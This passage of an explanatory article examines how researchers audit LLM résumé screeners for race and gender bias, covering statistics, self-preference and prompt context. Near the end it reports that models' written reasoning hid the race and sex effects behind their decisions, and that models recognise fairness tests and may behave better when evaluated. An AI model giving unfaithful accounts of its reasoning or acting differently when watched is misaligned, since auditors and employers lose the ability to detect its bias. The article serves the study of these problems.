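Talenteria (2026) replied that it was using GPT-4-generation OpenAI models at the time and has since moved to the GPT-5 family. It accepted that AI evaluations can vary somewhat and pointed out that qualified human reviewers also weigh the same CV differently. The comparison is fair, but nobody measured how much human reviewers would have varied on these CVs. Manatal did not respond. The tests covered only a handful of CVs on two products, so they show that such inconsistency occurs but not how common it is.

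Inconsistency matters in a bias audit because it creates discordant pairs even when the evaluator is unbiased. If an evaluator passes an applicant with probability p on each attempt, two identical applications receive different decisions with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 50% when p is 0.5 and 18% when p is 0.9. A researcher who changed the name and counted how often the decision changed could mistake all of these differences for an effect of the name.

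*Instability Floors* (2026), a paper on fairness audits of medical LLM agents, explains that a count of changed decisions ignores the direction of the changes, which McNemar's test takes into account. Setting the temperature to zero makes the answers more consistent, but Vohra and Ravikiran caution that it does not guarantee identical answers.

Researchers can measure the instability with two extra comparisons. Sending the same application twice under the same name shows how much the evaluator varies between requests. Replacing one White name with another shows how often a change of name alters the decision even when the implied race stays the same. The second comparison would help explain why GPT-oss-120b had so many discordant pairs in both directions.

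Without such a baseline, individual examples can mislead. Roy and colleagues found no significant average difference in scores between surnames associated with India's Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, which have constitutional protection, and other Indian surnames. Yet GPT-OSS-120B gave one weakened résumé 55 points under the name Pooja Nadar, which has a protected-group surname, and 78 under Pooja Duraisamy. Other examples went in the opposite direction. The researchers picked these cases after seeing the results, and noise alone would produce some large differences among so many scores.

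### Yes or no, a grade, or a score out of 100

The form of an evaluator's answer affects how much of its judgement a researcher can see. Roy and colleagues tested this with 14 jobs in India across computing, law, healthcare operations, medicine and education. They followed the method of Castleman and colleagues, starting with a résumé that met every requirement and removing up to three required qualifications or adding up to three preferred ones. Four models judged each résumé 20 times.

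The table gives the number of jobs, out of 14, for which the average judgement fell after the researchers removed one or three required qualifications. For yes/no answers, a fall means the model shortlisted the résumé less often.

| Evaluator | One removed: yes/no | One removed: 1–5 | One removed: 0–100 | Three removed: yes/no | Three removed: 1–5 | Three removed: 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
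| MiniMax-M3 | 1 | 9 | 12 | 5 | 10 | 13 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 7 | 13 | 11 | 12 | 14 | 14 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 0 | 6 | 11 | 2 | 10 | 14 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10 | 11 | 14 | 11 | 13 | 14 |

Yes/no answers hid differences that appeared in the scores. For a software engineering job, MiniMax-M3's average score fell from 72.0 to 59.5 when three required qualifications were removed from the résumé, but the model still shortlisted it every time. An employer who relied on the yes/no answer would have interviewed a candidate without those qualifications.

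The 100-point score usually responded most, but part of its lead comes from Roy and colleagues counting any fall in the average, however small. If the missing qualification had no effect on a model's scores, random variation would still lower the average in about half of the jobs. Yes-or-no answers show no such variation when a model answers yes all 20 times. The contrast is still too large for this to explain all of it, particularly where the score fell in all 14 jobs.

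The researchers also tried a rubric, in which the model marks each qualification as present, absent or unclear. All four models reliably detected added qualifications. They were much worse at detecting missing ones, with rates ranging from 26% for MiniMax-M3 to 87% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A recruiter can check individual rubric entries against the résumé, but a rubric that wrongly marks a skill as present could falsely reassure the recruiter.

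The expected answers were also open to dispute. Roy and colleagues asked experts in the relevant fields to compare original and altered résumés, and the experts went against the intended order in 20% of their 186 judgements. They saw only résumés in which a single qualification had been changed, and the change was highlighted. Some of the models' apparent errors on small changes may therefore be reasonable disagreements.

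The same score can also mean different things for different models. Roy and colleagues looked for the cutoff at which each model's scores best reproduced its own yes/no decisions. It was 53 for MiniMax-M3, 56 for Nemotron-3-Ultra, and 73 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-OSS-120B. Even at the best cutoff, the scores of the last two models matched their decisions only about 80% of the time, with acceptances and rejections weighted equally. A callback gap calculated by applying a cutoff to scores can therefore differ from the gap in the same model's yes/no decisions. If the target process makes yes/no decisions, the researcher has to measure the gap in that format too.

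### What does a null result mean?

If an audit finds no significant difference between the pass rates of Emily and Lakisha, the evaluator may treat the two names alike. But it may also have passed almost everyone, made decisions that depended little on the details of the résumés, or judged too few pairs for the audit to detect a real gap.

A positive control helps distinguish these explanations. The researcher plants a difference that the evaluator should detect and checks whether it appears in the results. *Minimal But Conditional* (2026), an audit of three models, includes a control to confirm that the models could detect real differences in candidate quality. The audit then tested whether weaker candidates, a looser prompt and language about cultural fit would produce bias. Effects of race and gender stayed very small. These results are more convincing than a single null result, although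 one prompt cannot fully cover the effect of realistic context.

A control with good and poor candidates shows that the evaluator reads the résumés, but not that the audit could detect a small gap, because the candidates differ far more than two names do. A researcher could plant a gap closer in size to the one being studied by removing a required qualification from Lakisha's résumé in a randomly chosen 4% of pairs. If the evaluator would have passed all of those résumés and now rejects them, the callback gap should widen by 4 points. MiniMax-M3's yes/no answers responded to one missing qualification in only one job out of 14, so most of the planted gap would not appear in its decisions. A null result for names from such an evaluator would be very weak evidence of no bias.

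As a control, Vohra and Ravikiran planted differences of known size in their medical triage rankings. They estimated a planted difference of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.10 as 0.08, but the confidence interval for the smaller one ran from −0.07 to 0.22, so they could not distinguish it from zero. They acknowledge that the control is reliable only for differences of about 0.25 or more, a threshold larger than the effects in dispute. They also seem to have planted the differences in the rankings and not in the applications. If so, the control tests the statistical analysis but not the model's sensitivity to names.

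Vohra and Ravikiran's stronger evidence comes from an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out an effect of a stated size. They set their margin in advance at 0.067 places, the ranking penalty that an earlier study of charitable aid had reported for Asian claimants. With extra data, they could rule out a penalty for Black applicants of more than 0.052 places in hiring. In lending and triage, their design could reliably detect only effects of at least 0.132 and 0.232 places respectively, so a penalty of 0.067 could have gone unnoticed. The finding of "no significant bias" is therefore much stronger for hiring than for lending or triage.

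### How many pairs does an audit need?

Researchers can calculate in advance how small a gap their audit could detect. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) sets out the formula for comparing systems that answer questions about videos, but it applies equally to any paired test with two possible outcomes. Let d be the share of pairs that are discordant and g the gap as a proportion, so that 1 percentage point is 0.01. The number of pairs needed is

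n = (1.960 + 0.842)² × d / g²

The first number sets the significance level at 5% and the second sets the power at 80%. Power is the chance that the audit will find a gap of that size if it exists.

In the audit by Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5-turbo gave different decisions in 5.8% of pairs. At that rate, a researcher needs 7.85 × 0.058 / 0.0001, or about 4,550 pairs, to detect a gap of 1 percentage point. If the true gap were 1 point, about 264 of those pairs would get different decisions, with about 155 favoring one group and 109 the other. Because the formula squares the gap, detecting a gap of half a point requires four times as many pairs, about 18,200. A gap of 2.1 points, like the one among employers, requires about 1,030.

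These numbers change with the evaluator. Only 2.3% of Gemma-4-31B's pairs were discordant, so about 1,800 pairs would be enough to detect a 1-point gap. For Llama-3.1-8B the share was 15.2%, and about 11,900 pairs would be needed. An inconsistent evaluator requires a larger sample even if its inconsistency is unrelated to names. A researcher therefore has to estimate the share of discordant pairs in a pilot that uses the same model, prompt and answer format as the main study.

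Pairing greatly reduces the number of cases an evaluation needs. In 40 comparisons of models on a benchmark, *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that an unpaired test needed a median of 2.15 times as many cases as a paired one. The reduction is larger in the hiring example, where GPT-3.5-turbo passed 91% of candidates. At that rate, an audit with unmatched résumés would need about 12,900 for each group.

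The same arithmetic helps interpret published null results. GPT-oss-120b showed a non-significant gap of −0.16 points over 24,024 pairs. Its discordant pairs imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.6 to +0.3 points, which excludes a gap as large as the one among employers but not a half-point preference for Black-named applicants. Smaller studies can miss larger gaps. Arcuschin and colleagues had 1,336 hiring applications, enough to reliably detect only gaps of about 1.8 points or more at a 5.8% split rate. Their significance threshold was stricter than 5% because they tested many features at once, and the smallest hiring effect they report is 2.7 points.

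Sending each application several times and averaging the answers can reduce the noise. *AgentFairBench* (2026) reports simulated power for small hiring audits that do this. With 12 matched sets of applications and two calls for each, the chance of detecting an effect of half a standard deviation is 33%, and with 24 sets it is 66%. It rises to 97% with about 50 sets and two calls, or with 36 sets and three calls, and these two designs use roughly the same total number of calls.

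Repeated calls only average out variation in the evaluator's answers to the same material, so they can't make up for a narrow choice of jobs or names. Pairs built on the same job posting may also resemble one another and so carry less information than the same number of independent pairs. Gao and colleagues repeated their analysis with the posting as the unit, and their main conclusions did not change.

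Even a very large audit can miss preferences that cancel out. If an evaluator favours women for nursing jobs and men for building jobs, the two kinds of discordant pair can balance and give an average gap of zero. In simulations in *Instability Floors*, a test of the average direction had almost no power to detect effects whose direction alternated from case to case. A researcher who suspects such a pattern should choose the groups of jobs in advance and compare their gaps. Detecting a 1-point difference between the gaps of two equally large groups takes four times as many pairs in total as detecting a 1-point gap overall, or about 18,200 pairs at GPT-3.5-turbo's split rate.

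## What happens when language models write the applications too?

Applicants can also have a language model write or polish their applications, so an LLM evaluator may be reading an LLM's work. To measure how this affects the evaluator's decisions, researchers keep the candidate the same and change who or what wrote the text. But an evaluator can respond to style as well as substance, and it may favour text that it wrote itself, a tendency called self-preference.

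### Why one evaluator is not enough

Suppose models A and B each write a cover letter for the same candidate, and model A scores both letters out of 10. It gives its own letter 7.5 and B's letter 6.0. A may write better letters, or it may score its own style higher. Having A score the letters again wouldn't separate these two explanations, because both would affect the new scores in the same way.

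Suppose B also scores the same letters, giving A's letter 6.5 and its own 6.0. This is the smallest possible crossed design, in which every evaluator model reads the work of every writer model. Both models score A's letter higher, A by 1.5 points and B by 0.5. If the two models favour their own work equally, each does so by 0.5 points, and without that preference A's letter would lead by 1.0, the average of the two gaps.

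That conclusion depends on the assumption, because the same four scores would appear if A's letter had a lead of only 0.5 points, A added a full point to its own letter, and B had no self-preference. A third evaluator that wrote neither letter can help decide between these explanations, so larger crossed designs are more informative.

Even in a large study, evaluators' agreement in scoring A's letters higher doesn't show that the letters are better. The evaluators may favor the same qualities because their developers train them on similar text and in similar ways. To call A's letters better, a researcher needs a standard from outside the models, such as the judgement of human readers.

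### Do models prefer their own résumés to human ones?

Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, started with 2,245 résumés that people had posted on a résumé-building site before LLMs were in wide use. They removed the summary at the top of each résumé, typically about 50 words long, and had nine models write new ones from the rest of the document, leaving the jobs, education and skills unchanged. They then showed each model its own summary next to the human one, in random order and without the rest of the résumé, and asked it to choose the stronger.

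Their first measure is the share of choices in which the model picked its own summary minus the share in which it picked the human one. Eight of the nine models preferred their own, by 26 to 98 percentage points. Since the model always picked one of the two, a gap of 26 points means it picked its own summary 63% of the time, and a gap of 98 points means 99%.

This measure doesn't control for quality. A model may write clearer summaries than the average job seeker, and an evaluator that picks the clearer one is doing its job. The second measure therefore asks how much of the preference remains between texts of equal quality. The researchers estimated it with a regression that accounts for length, word choice, tone, grammar and how closely the summary matches the rest of the résumé. If β is the advantage that remains for the model's own text, in log-odds, the gap in percentage points is

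100 × (e^β − 1) / (e^β + 1)

A β of 2.3, for example, gives about 82 points. The five larger models for which Xu, Li and Jiang report this measure had gaps of 67 to 82 points. Mistral-7B had a gap of 28 points, Llama 3.2 3B had one of 11.6, and Llama 3.2 1B showed no self-preference.

The controls can't capture whether a summary picks out the candidate's most relevant achievement, so some of the remaining gap may reflect real differences in quality. They also include tone and pronoun use, which are partly matters of taste, so they may remove some of the preference they are meant to isolate.

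The researchers paid 18 people recruited online to judge pairs of summaries, as a check that didn't depend on text statistics. An evaluator with no self-preference should agree with people's choices equally often whether they preferred the human's summary or the model's. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B failed this test, and tended to choose their own summary even where people preferred the human one. Each person judged only 30 pairs, with three people for each comparison, so the results are better evidence of the preference's direction than of its size.

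It is less clear that the models prefer their own writing in particular. Each evaluator compared its own summary with a human one or another model's, but none compared another model's summary with a human one. Without that comparison, the results can't distinguish a preference for the model's own prose from a preference for LLM prose in general. If GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek's summaries to human ones just as strongly, most of the effect would not be self-preference.

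The comparisons between models suggest that this is a real possibility. For each pair of models, we can calculate the lead that both evaluators agree on and their average lean towards their own text, as in the example with A and B. The first two columns of figures below are gaps in selection rates from Xu, Li and Jiang, before any control for quality. The last two are the lead and the lean, calculated from those gaps. A plus sign in the first three columns means a preference for the first writer.

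| Writers compared | Gap when the first model evaluates | Gap when the second model evaluates | Agreed lead | Average lean towards own text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o | +28 | +39 | +33.5 | −5.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B | +69 | +6.7 | +37.9 | +31.2 |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B | +45 | −1.6 | +21.7 | +23.3 |

DeepSeek and GPT-4o both preferred DeepSeek's summaries, and GPT-4o did so more strongly. If DeepSeek had been the only evaluator, its preference would have looked like a self-preference of 28 points. In the other two pairs, the models also agree on whose summaries are better, but they do seem to favour their own text as well.

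With quality controlled for, DeepSeek preferred its own summaries to Llama's by 15.5 points and to GPT-4o's by 12, while GPT-4o still preferred DeepSeek's to its own. These gaps are far smaller than the 67 to 82 points against human writing. This suggests that large models strongly prefer LLM prose, and that some also have a weaker preference for their own.

An applicant who only asks a model to polish a summary can benefit too. When the models revised the human summaries instead of writing new ones, the preference generally shrank, but for some models it still exceeded 90 points.

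### From a preference to a shortlist

To estimate the effect on hiring, Xu, Li and Jiang simulated shortlists in 24 occupations. Each pool contained two résumés for each of five candidates, one with the human summary and one with the evaluator's. The evaluator picked four of the ten. Résumés with its own summaries were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted, depending on the occupation, with the largest advantages in sales and accounting. If these percentages are ratios of selection rates, résumés with the evaluator's summaries took about 2.2 to 2.5 of the four places, compared with two in an even split.

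The researchers consider quality controlled here because both versions describe the same person. But this holds only the qualifications constant, not the quality of the writing, so the result corresponds to their first measure, not their second. The advantage also depends on the other résumés in the pool. Half of the résumés had a summary written by the evaluator's own model, and if all of them had one, no applicant would gain an advantage.

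Telling the models to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the text reduced the preference. The gap fell from 79 points to 30 for Llama, but only from 82 to 61 for GPT-4o and from 72 to 60 for DeepSeek. A majority vote with the two smallest Llama models worked better, leaving gaps of 23 to 30 points.

Much of the improvement from the vote could come from added noise. If coin tosses replaced the two small models, they would overrule the main evaluator a quarter of the time and so halve any gap, from 82 points to 41 for GPT-4o. Such noise would also make the panel worse at recognising strong candidates, so before adopting the panel, an employer would have to test it on pairs with a clearly better candidate, as Castleman and colleagues did with single models.

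### Eleven writers and nine evaluators

In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) used a much fuller crossed design, with cover letters instead of résumé summaries. They matched each of ten job advertisements with 50 real CVs, half of them a close fit and half a moderate one. Eleven models each wrote a letter for every candidate, for a total of 5,500 letters. Two of the eleven were small models that run on a laptop. The other nine also scored every candidate from 1 to 10, four times, on the CV alone, the letter alone and both together. All candidates had the same gender-neutral name.

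The evaluators largely agreed in how they ranked the writers. When they saw only the letters, their rankings had an average correlation of 0.63, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. Relative to each evaluator's average, letters by Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.45 points higher and those by GPT-4o-mini 0.44 higher. Letters by GPT-5-mini, which is newer than GPT-4o-mini, scored 0.12 lower than average, and those by Llama-3.1-8B, one of the laptop models, scored 0.53 lower.

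Once the evaluators also saw the CV, the writer mattered much less. The correlation fell to 0.27, and the largest average advantage fell to 0.12 points, shared by GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash. GPT-4o-mini dropped from near the top to slightly below average. For comparison, close-fit candidates scored 2.25 points higher than moderate ones on their CVs alone. The preferences that Xu, Li and Jiang found might also shrink if the evaluator read whole résumés, since their models had only summaries to choose between.

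The crossed design also helps separate self-preference from a general preference for a writer's letters. With the CV visible, DeepSeek V4 Flash scored its own letters 0.22 points above its average, GPT-5-mini 0.19 and Gemini 3.5 Flash 0.14. But the nine evaluators together also scored these writers' letters above average, by 0.10, 0.12 and 0.12 points respectively. Subtracting these shared margins leaves about 0.12 points of self-preference for DeepSeek, 0.07 for GPT-5-mini and only 0.02 for Gemini.

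### How many candidates lose their place?

Pagan and colleagues translated these scores into changes of rank. For each job, they ranked the 50 candidates by the evaluator's scores for the CVs alone and called the top 25 the strong candidates. They then gave the strong candidates letters by one writer and the others letters by another, ranked everyone again, and counted how many strong candidates fell out of the top 25.

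Some strong candidates lose their place even when the same model writes every letter, because many scores are close together. On average, this happened to 8.2% of the strong candidates, or about two out of 25. In the worst pairing, the strong candidates had letters by Llama-3.1-8B and the others had letters by DeepSeek V3.2. This displaced a further 7.3% of the strong candidates on average across the nine evaluators, or 1.8 out of 25, for a total of nearly four. With some evaluators and pairings, the extra loss reached 12.8%, or 3.2 candidates.

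It is unlikely that every strong candidate would use the weakest writer while every rival used one of the best. In a real pool, both groups would use a mixture of tools, so the letters would hurt some strong candidates and help others. "Strong" also means only that the same evaluator ranked the CV in the top half. No recruiter judged the candidates, and none of them had applied for these jobs. Even the close-fit CVs averaged only about 4 out of 10, below the scoring guide's standard for a qualified applicant.

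Pagan and colleagues worry most about applicants who can't pay for a good model and have to run a small one at home. That concern may be misplaced, because large AI companies offer free chatbots, and someone with little money is more likely to use one than to install Llama. People who write their own letters may be at a greater disadvantage, but this study didn't include any.

### Is the shared ranking about quality?

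Pagan and colleagues measured nineteen features of the letters and estimated how strongly each evaluator rewarded them when it saw only the letter. The evaluators rewarded similarity to the job advertisement by far the most, followed by ease of reading. GPT-4o-mini's letters were the most similar to the advertisement, which helps explain its high rank. DeepSeek-R1-8B, the other laptop model, wrote the shortest letters, and all nine evaluators preferred longer ones.

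Some of this arguably reflects quality, since a letter that addresses the job is better than one that doesn't, and many human readers would agree. But a letter can also resemble a job advertisement by repeating its phrases, which gives no information about the candidate. Human readers would have to score the same letters to find out which of these the models reward.

Xu, Li and Jiang suspect that self-preference arises because a model implicitly recognises its own text, since earlier research had linked self-recognition to self-preference. Pagan and colleagues found little need for this explanation. When they analysed scores with the CV visible, the measured features accounted for almost as much of the remaining variation as the writer's identity did. A model might therefore favour its own letters because it writes in the style it rewards, without recognising them as its own.

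No evaluator was neutral in every setting. Gemini 3.5 Flash was the most sensitive to the choice of writer when given only letters, but the least sensitive when also given the CV. DeepSeek V3.2 became more sensitive with the CV, which made it the most sensitive of the nine. A researcher who wants an evaluator with little stylistic preference therefore has to test it on the same kind of documents the main study uses.

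### Gender bias in the writing and in the scoring

A writing tool can also treat two applicants differently before any evaluator sees their applications. *Automating Inequality?*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in November 2026, traced gender bias through both writing and evaluation. According to Antipov (2026), in *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ*, six models wrote 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations in the American labour market, or 60 for each occupation and model. The models were Llama 3.3 70B, Grok 4.1, Mistral Large 3, DeepSeek 3.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT 5.4. In the study's registered plan, *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination*, the prompt describes the job seeker as a woman, as a man or without mentioning gender.

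Antipov reports that the résumés models wrote for women put more emphasis than those for men on friendliness, helping colleagues and taking on extra duties, which rarely earn a promotion. The researchers deleted names, pronouns and other direct signs of gender, then trained a separate program to guess from the remaining words whether the model had been writing for a man or a woman. It was right 81% of the time. Swapping names on finished résumés would miss this difference because it leaves the wording unchanged.

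The researchers also changed the stated gender on the same document to separate the two biases. In a hypothetical example, a résumé that a model wrote for a man scores 80 with a man's label, and one it wrote for a woman with the same background scores 78 with a woman's label. If the woman's résumé scores 79.5 with a man's label, the wording accounts for 0.5 points of the difference and the label accounts for the other 1.5. Keita and colleagues separated wording from gender signals in a similar way for salary estimates, but they supplied the gendered wording, whereas here the models produced it.

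The PNAS study found that models could score the same résumé differently when only the stated gender changed, and that the wording the models had chosen also affected the score. A general preference for LLM prose can't explain a gap between men and women if the same model wrote both résumés, because it would raise both scores. A style preference could still contribute to the gap if the evaluator preferred a style closer to the one used in the men's résumés.

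### Why the average is near zero

Women scored about 2.7% lower than men in occupations where they hold less than 10% of the jobs, and higher by about the same proportion where they hold more than 80%. Across all occupations, the two differences nearly cancelled out.

The average therefore depends on which jobs the researcher includes. An audit that takes 70% of its jobs from the first kind of occupation and 30% from the second would find an average penalty for women of about 1.1%. With the proportions reversed, it would find an advantage of the same size for the same evaluator.

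Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi had seen a similar division with Indian job advertisements and older open models. They report in their abstract that callback rates for women were lower in male-dominated occupations and higher in female-associated ones, but most of the models favoured men overall, especially for better-paid jobs.

In SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026), Carlos Carrasco Farré of Toulouse Business School argues that this cancelling explains why earlier studies contradicted one another, but it can explain only some of the contradictions. Rozado tested 22 models on 70 occupations, and every model favoured women overall. Either his occupations leaned heavily towards jobs that women usually hold, or asking models to choose between two candidates produced a preference that scoring each candidate separately didn't. Carrasco Farré's advice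 to audit each occupation separately applies in either case.

A small difference in scores can have a larger effect on who passes the first round of selection. When the researchers simulated that round, women in the most male-dominated occupations were 4.8 percentage points less likely to pass. The models also recommended salaries for women that were 1.6% lower on average, or about $79 on a monthly salary of $5,000. In occupations with especially large pay gaps, the difference was up to about $186.

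These results depend partly on how the applicant's gender was indicated. When it was indicated by name instead of stated explicitly, five of the six models still recommended less for women in occupations with large pay gaps, but GPT 5.4 recommended more. Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026) adds that the experiments were in English and did not follow anyone through a real hiring process.

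### What instructions and better information changed

Asking the models to be gender-neutral changed very little. Asking them to favour women raised women's scores by more than 20%, according to SMC España, compared with an original penalty of 2.7% in male-dominated jobs. Their scores rose in every kind of occupation, including those where women already had the advantage. An employer can't rely on one sentence in a prompt to remove the original bias, and could create a larger one in favour of women.

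More information about the applicant's education and experience reduced the differences in writing but not the bias in scoring. This makes sense because a model that knows little about an applicant has to guess. Stanford (2025) describes a study in *Nature* in which ChatGPT, given the same initial information, wrote résumés that portrayed hypothetical women as younger and less experienced than men. Those differences are in the résumé's facts, not just its tone. A full work history leaves the model less to invent, so experiments whose prompts give few details probably overstate the writing bias faced by applicants who provide one.

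### When the employer's software rewrites the application

An employer's tool may also summarize each résumé before a recruiter sees it. *Bias in the Tails*, the study of résumé summaries from the first section, examines this step by giving a simulated hiring manager summaries of résumés with different names.

Summaries vary from one request to the next, as scores do, so the researcher also has to compare summaries written under the same name.

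The study found very small differences in average sentence length, but this doesn't rule out rare, serious omissions. Suppose the software omits an essential licence from 1% of summaries under one name and 3% under another. Average length would hardly change, but if every applicant with the licence would otherwise have advanced, the callback gap would be two percentage points, about the size of the racial gap among American employers.

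### Which findings need a real LLM screener?

Self-preference affects an applicant only if an LLM reads the application, and probably only a minority of US employers screen with AI of any kind. A preference for one particular model's writing also requires that the applicant write with that model and the employer screen with a model that prefers it. A general preference for LLM prose doesn't require this match, so it would affect more people wherever LLMs screen applications.

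The bias in the PNAS study's scoring step is also a property of the evaluators and would have to be measured again in human recruiters, but the difference in the writing exists regardless of who reads it. If a résumé describes a woman as helpful where a man's would have described him as a leader, the writing tool has changed the information the recruiter receives about her. The simulated evaluator only estimates how that change affects her chances.

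The salary recommendations can do harm even without a screener. Antipov points out that a woman may take the model's figure as an objective valuation and ask for less in the interview, without knowing that a man would have received a higher figure.

Human employers may respond to AI writing for reasons that these studies could not detect by testing LLM evaluators. Xu, Li and Jiang cite research by Wiles and colleagues in which algorithmic writing help improved résumés and increased hiring. Pagan and colleagues cite Galdin and Silbert's study of the platform Freelancer.com, in which widespread AI use made written applications much less informative and high-ability workers were hired 19% less often. Better writing can help the first applicants who use a tool, but if everyone uses it, employers can no longer tell from the writing who is able.

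People also react to knowing that an applicant used AI. Fortune (2026) reports an experiment in which reviewers read the same résumé under the name Emily or James, after being told that AI had helped write it. Reviewers were 22% more likely to question Emily's trustworthiness than James's, and twice as likely to doubt her competence. One wrote that Emily couldn't even write a CV herself, while another excused James as needing a bit of help.

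A researcher could put the same disclosure in an LLM evaluator's prompt, but the model might react quite differently. Pagan and colleagues cite work by Saraf and colleagues in which attaching a model's name to a text shifted evaluators' preferences by up to 50%, regardless of who wrote it. Claude favoured text labelled as its own, while Gemini favoured text falsely labelled as Claude's.

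## What does a single-prompt test leave out of a real hiring process?

The audit by Gao and colleagues used a short prompt and a one-word answer to represent the whole hiring decision. An employer's software may be given several pages about the company and the job. Its answer then feeds into a process where interviews are limited, a recruiter can overrule the software, and applicants are also applying to other firms. These differences can make the callback gap larger or smaller than the one measured with a short prompt, or remove it.

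### Company details and a strict standard

Earlier studies had found that a sentence telling a model not to discriminate was enough to remove racial and gender gaps from its decisions. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether this still worked in a fuller prompt. They changed the names on 111 real information technology résumés to signal race and sex. The model acted as a screening agent, and every prompt contained one of four warnings against bias, from a reminder about discrimination law to a detailed statement of fair hiring principles. They averaged the results over the four warnings.

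With a short prompt, the racial gap in interview rates was under 2 percentage points for all four open models tested. The longer prompt added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its public careers page. When the company was Meta, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 points to 11, in favour of Black candidates. Gaps of 6 to 9 points appeared for GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

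The gap disappeared in these three commercial models when they had to write brief reasoning before answering. It came back when the prompt also told them to accept only candidates in the top 10%. Karvonen and Marks used Claude 3.5 Sonnet for that test because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone. The largest average gaps were about 12 points, and some combinations of model, company and warning reached 15. Every gap favoured Black over White candidates and women over men.

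Nobody knows why the company details had this effect. Phrases like "people from all backgrounds" in Meta's description don't seem to be the reason, because the gaps stayed about the same after Karvonen and Marks removed them all. Part of the effect of the 10% rule may be arithmetic, since a lenient standard leaves little room for a gap and a stricter one creates more borderline cases. That doesn't obviously explain why a paragraph about company culture should matter.

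The models' written reasoning did not reveal their bias. In one setting, Claude 4 Sonnet chose to interview Black and female candidates 10 to 11 percentage points more often, and its decision on 63 résumés changed with the candidate's race or sex. None of its explanations for those résumés mentioned race or sex, which fits the hidden biases that Arcuschin and colleagues found.

Removing names would not have been enough either. Karvonen and Marks added an alumni group to anonymised résumés, and models favoured candidates linked to Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black institutions, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. A university can also signal prestige or region, so they looked for evidence inside the open models. A model represents text as long lists of numbers called activations. Using a separate, simpler dataset, they compared the average activations for Black and White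 people and took the difference as a "race direction", u. While the model read a résumé, they replaced each activation v with

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

where b is the midpoint between the two groups. Every candidate then has the same value along that direction. With a matching correction for sex, this kept gaps below 2.5 points in every setting, including the one with universities. The race direction came from data in which names or explicit statements signalled race, so the university gap was probably at least partly about race. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points. The method requires access to a model's activations, which customers of a closed commercial model don't have.

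Warnings against bias can also work in one product and fail in another. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) had coding agents grade answers that all came from the same model but were labeled with the names of different models. The agents gave higher scores to answers labeled with the name of a more capable model. Telling the agents to grade fairly removed this bias from Anthropic's Claude Code but not from OpenAI's Codex.

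It is unclear how far the hiring results apply to current models. Karvonen and Marks tested models from 2025 or earlier on résumés from one field, with prompts that typically lacked a detailed job description. Vohra and Ravikiran tested five newer models using short prompts without company details and found a racial callback gap of 0.2 points, indistinguishable from zero. The newer models may be fairer, or the short prompts may have failed to reveal bias. Extra context doesn't always create a gap, though. The audit *Minimal But Conditional* added language about cultural fit and found only very small effects. An employer can settle the question for its own tool by auditing it with the full text it receives.

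Some tools also reach a decision in several steps. *AgentFairBench* varies the number of steps around each decision and records whether a model requests more information about some groups than others, which a single yes or no can't show. It cites a credit-scoring simulation by Madigan and colleagues in which several models together produced a bias that no single model could account for. The form of the output may matter less. When Vohra and Ravikiran had models submit their decisions through a software function instead of as text, the callback gap was still not significant.

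### Artificial tests and realistic ones

Lum, Anthis and colleagues warned in *Bias in Language Models* (2024), a year before Karvonen and Marks, that artificial tests might not predict bias in realistic use. They call many common benchmarks "trick tests" because researchers design them to bring out a stereotype. In one, a model reads that a physician hired a secretary "because she was overwhelmed with clients" and has to work out who "she" is. In another, the model continues a phrase such as "accountant is", and the researchers compare the probabilities of male and female words.

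Lum and colleagues compared three such tests with three tasks closer to ordinary use. Seven models wrote bedtime stories about children who grow up to do a certain job, invented typical users of a product, and wrote exercises for learners of English. Using the artificial tests to pick the model that would be least biased in the realistic tasks succeeded no more often than picking at random.

A comparison of only seven models could easily have missed a moderate relationship. But results on the realistic tasks were also largely inconsistent with one another, which is a more serious problem for anyone who wants to certify a model as fair in general. A hiring audit is closer to real use than a pronoun puzzle, since employers do want a yes or no on a résumé. Even so, a model that does well with a researcher's short prompt may not do well with an employer's longer one.

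### When a model recognises the test

Developers train models to treat people equally, and four identical applications under four different names look like a fairness test. If a model recognises the test and answers more carefully than it would in real hiring, the audit will understate its bias. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that leading models can tell tests from ordinary use. It also describes an outside evaluator who declined to give a verdict on a model's alignment because its outputs so often mentioned being in a test.

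Vohra and Ravikiran measured how often models recognized their audits as fairness tests. In a new session, they showed each model a request it had already answered and asked what the request was for. When the applications differed only in the names, the models chose "fairness test" every time from a list and gave that answer 89% of the time in their own words. When the applications also differed in quality, the models identified a fairness test in only 2% of the answers they gave in their own words.

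With the list, the figure was 70% for these disguised audits but 74% for a placebo version in which all the names signalled the same group, so the list itself seems to have suggested the answer. The lower figure is therefore more believable, and it means researchers can disguise an audit quite well.

Disguising the test can also change the results. In *FairFund-Bench*, Lukk (2026) had fourteen models divide $10,000 among people who asked for help with rent, medical bills or education. When the requests differed only in the name, the models mostly split the money equally, and the racial disparity was $36. When each request also told a different story, the disparity was $121, about 5% of the $2,500 that each of four people would get from an equal split. Names were rotated among the stories so that the effect of race could still be measured.

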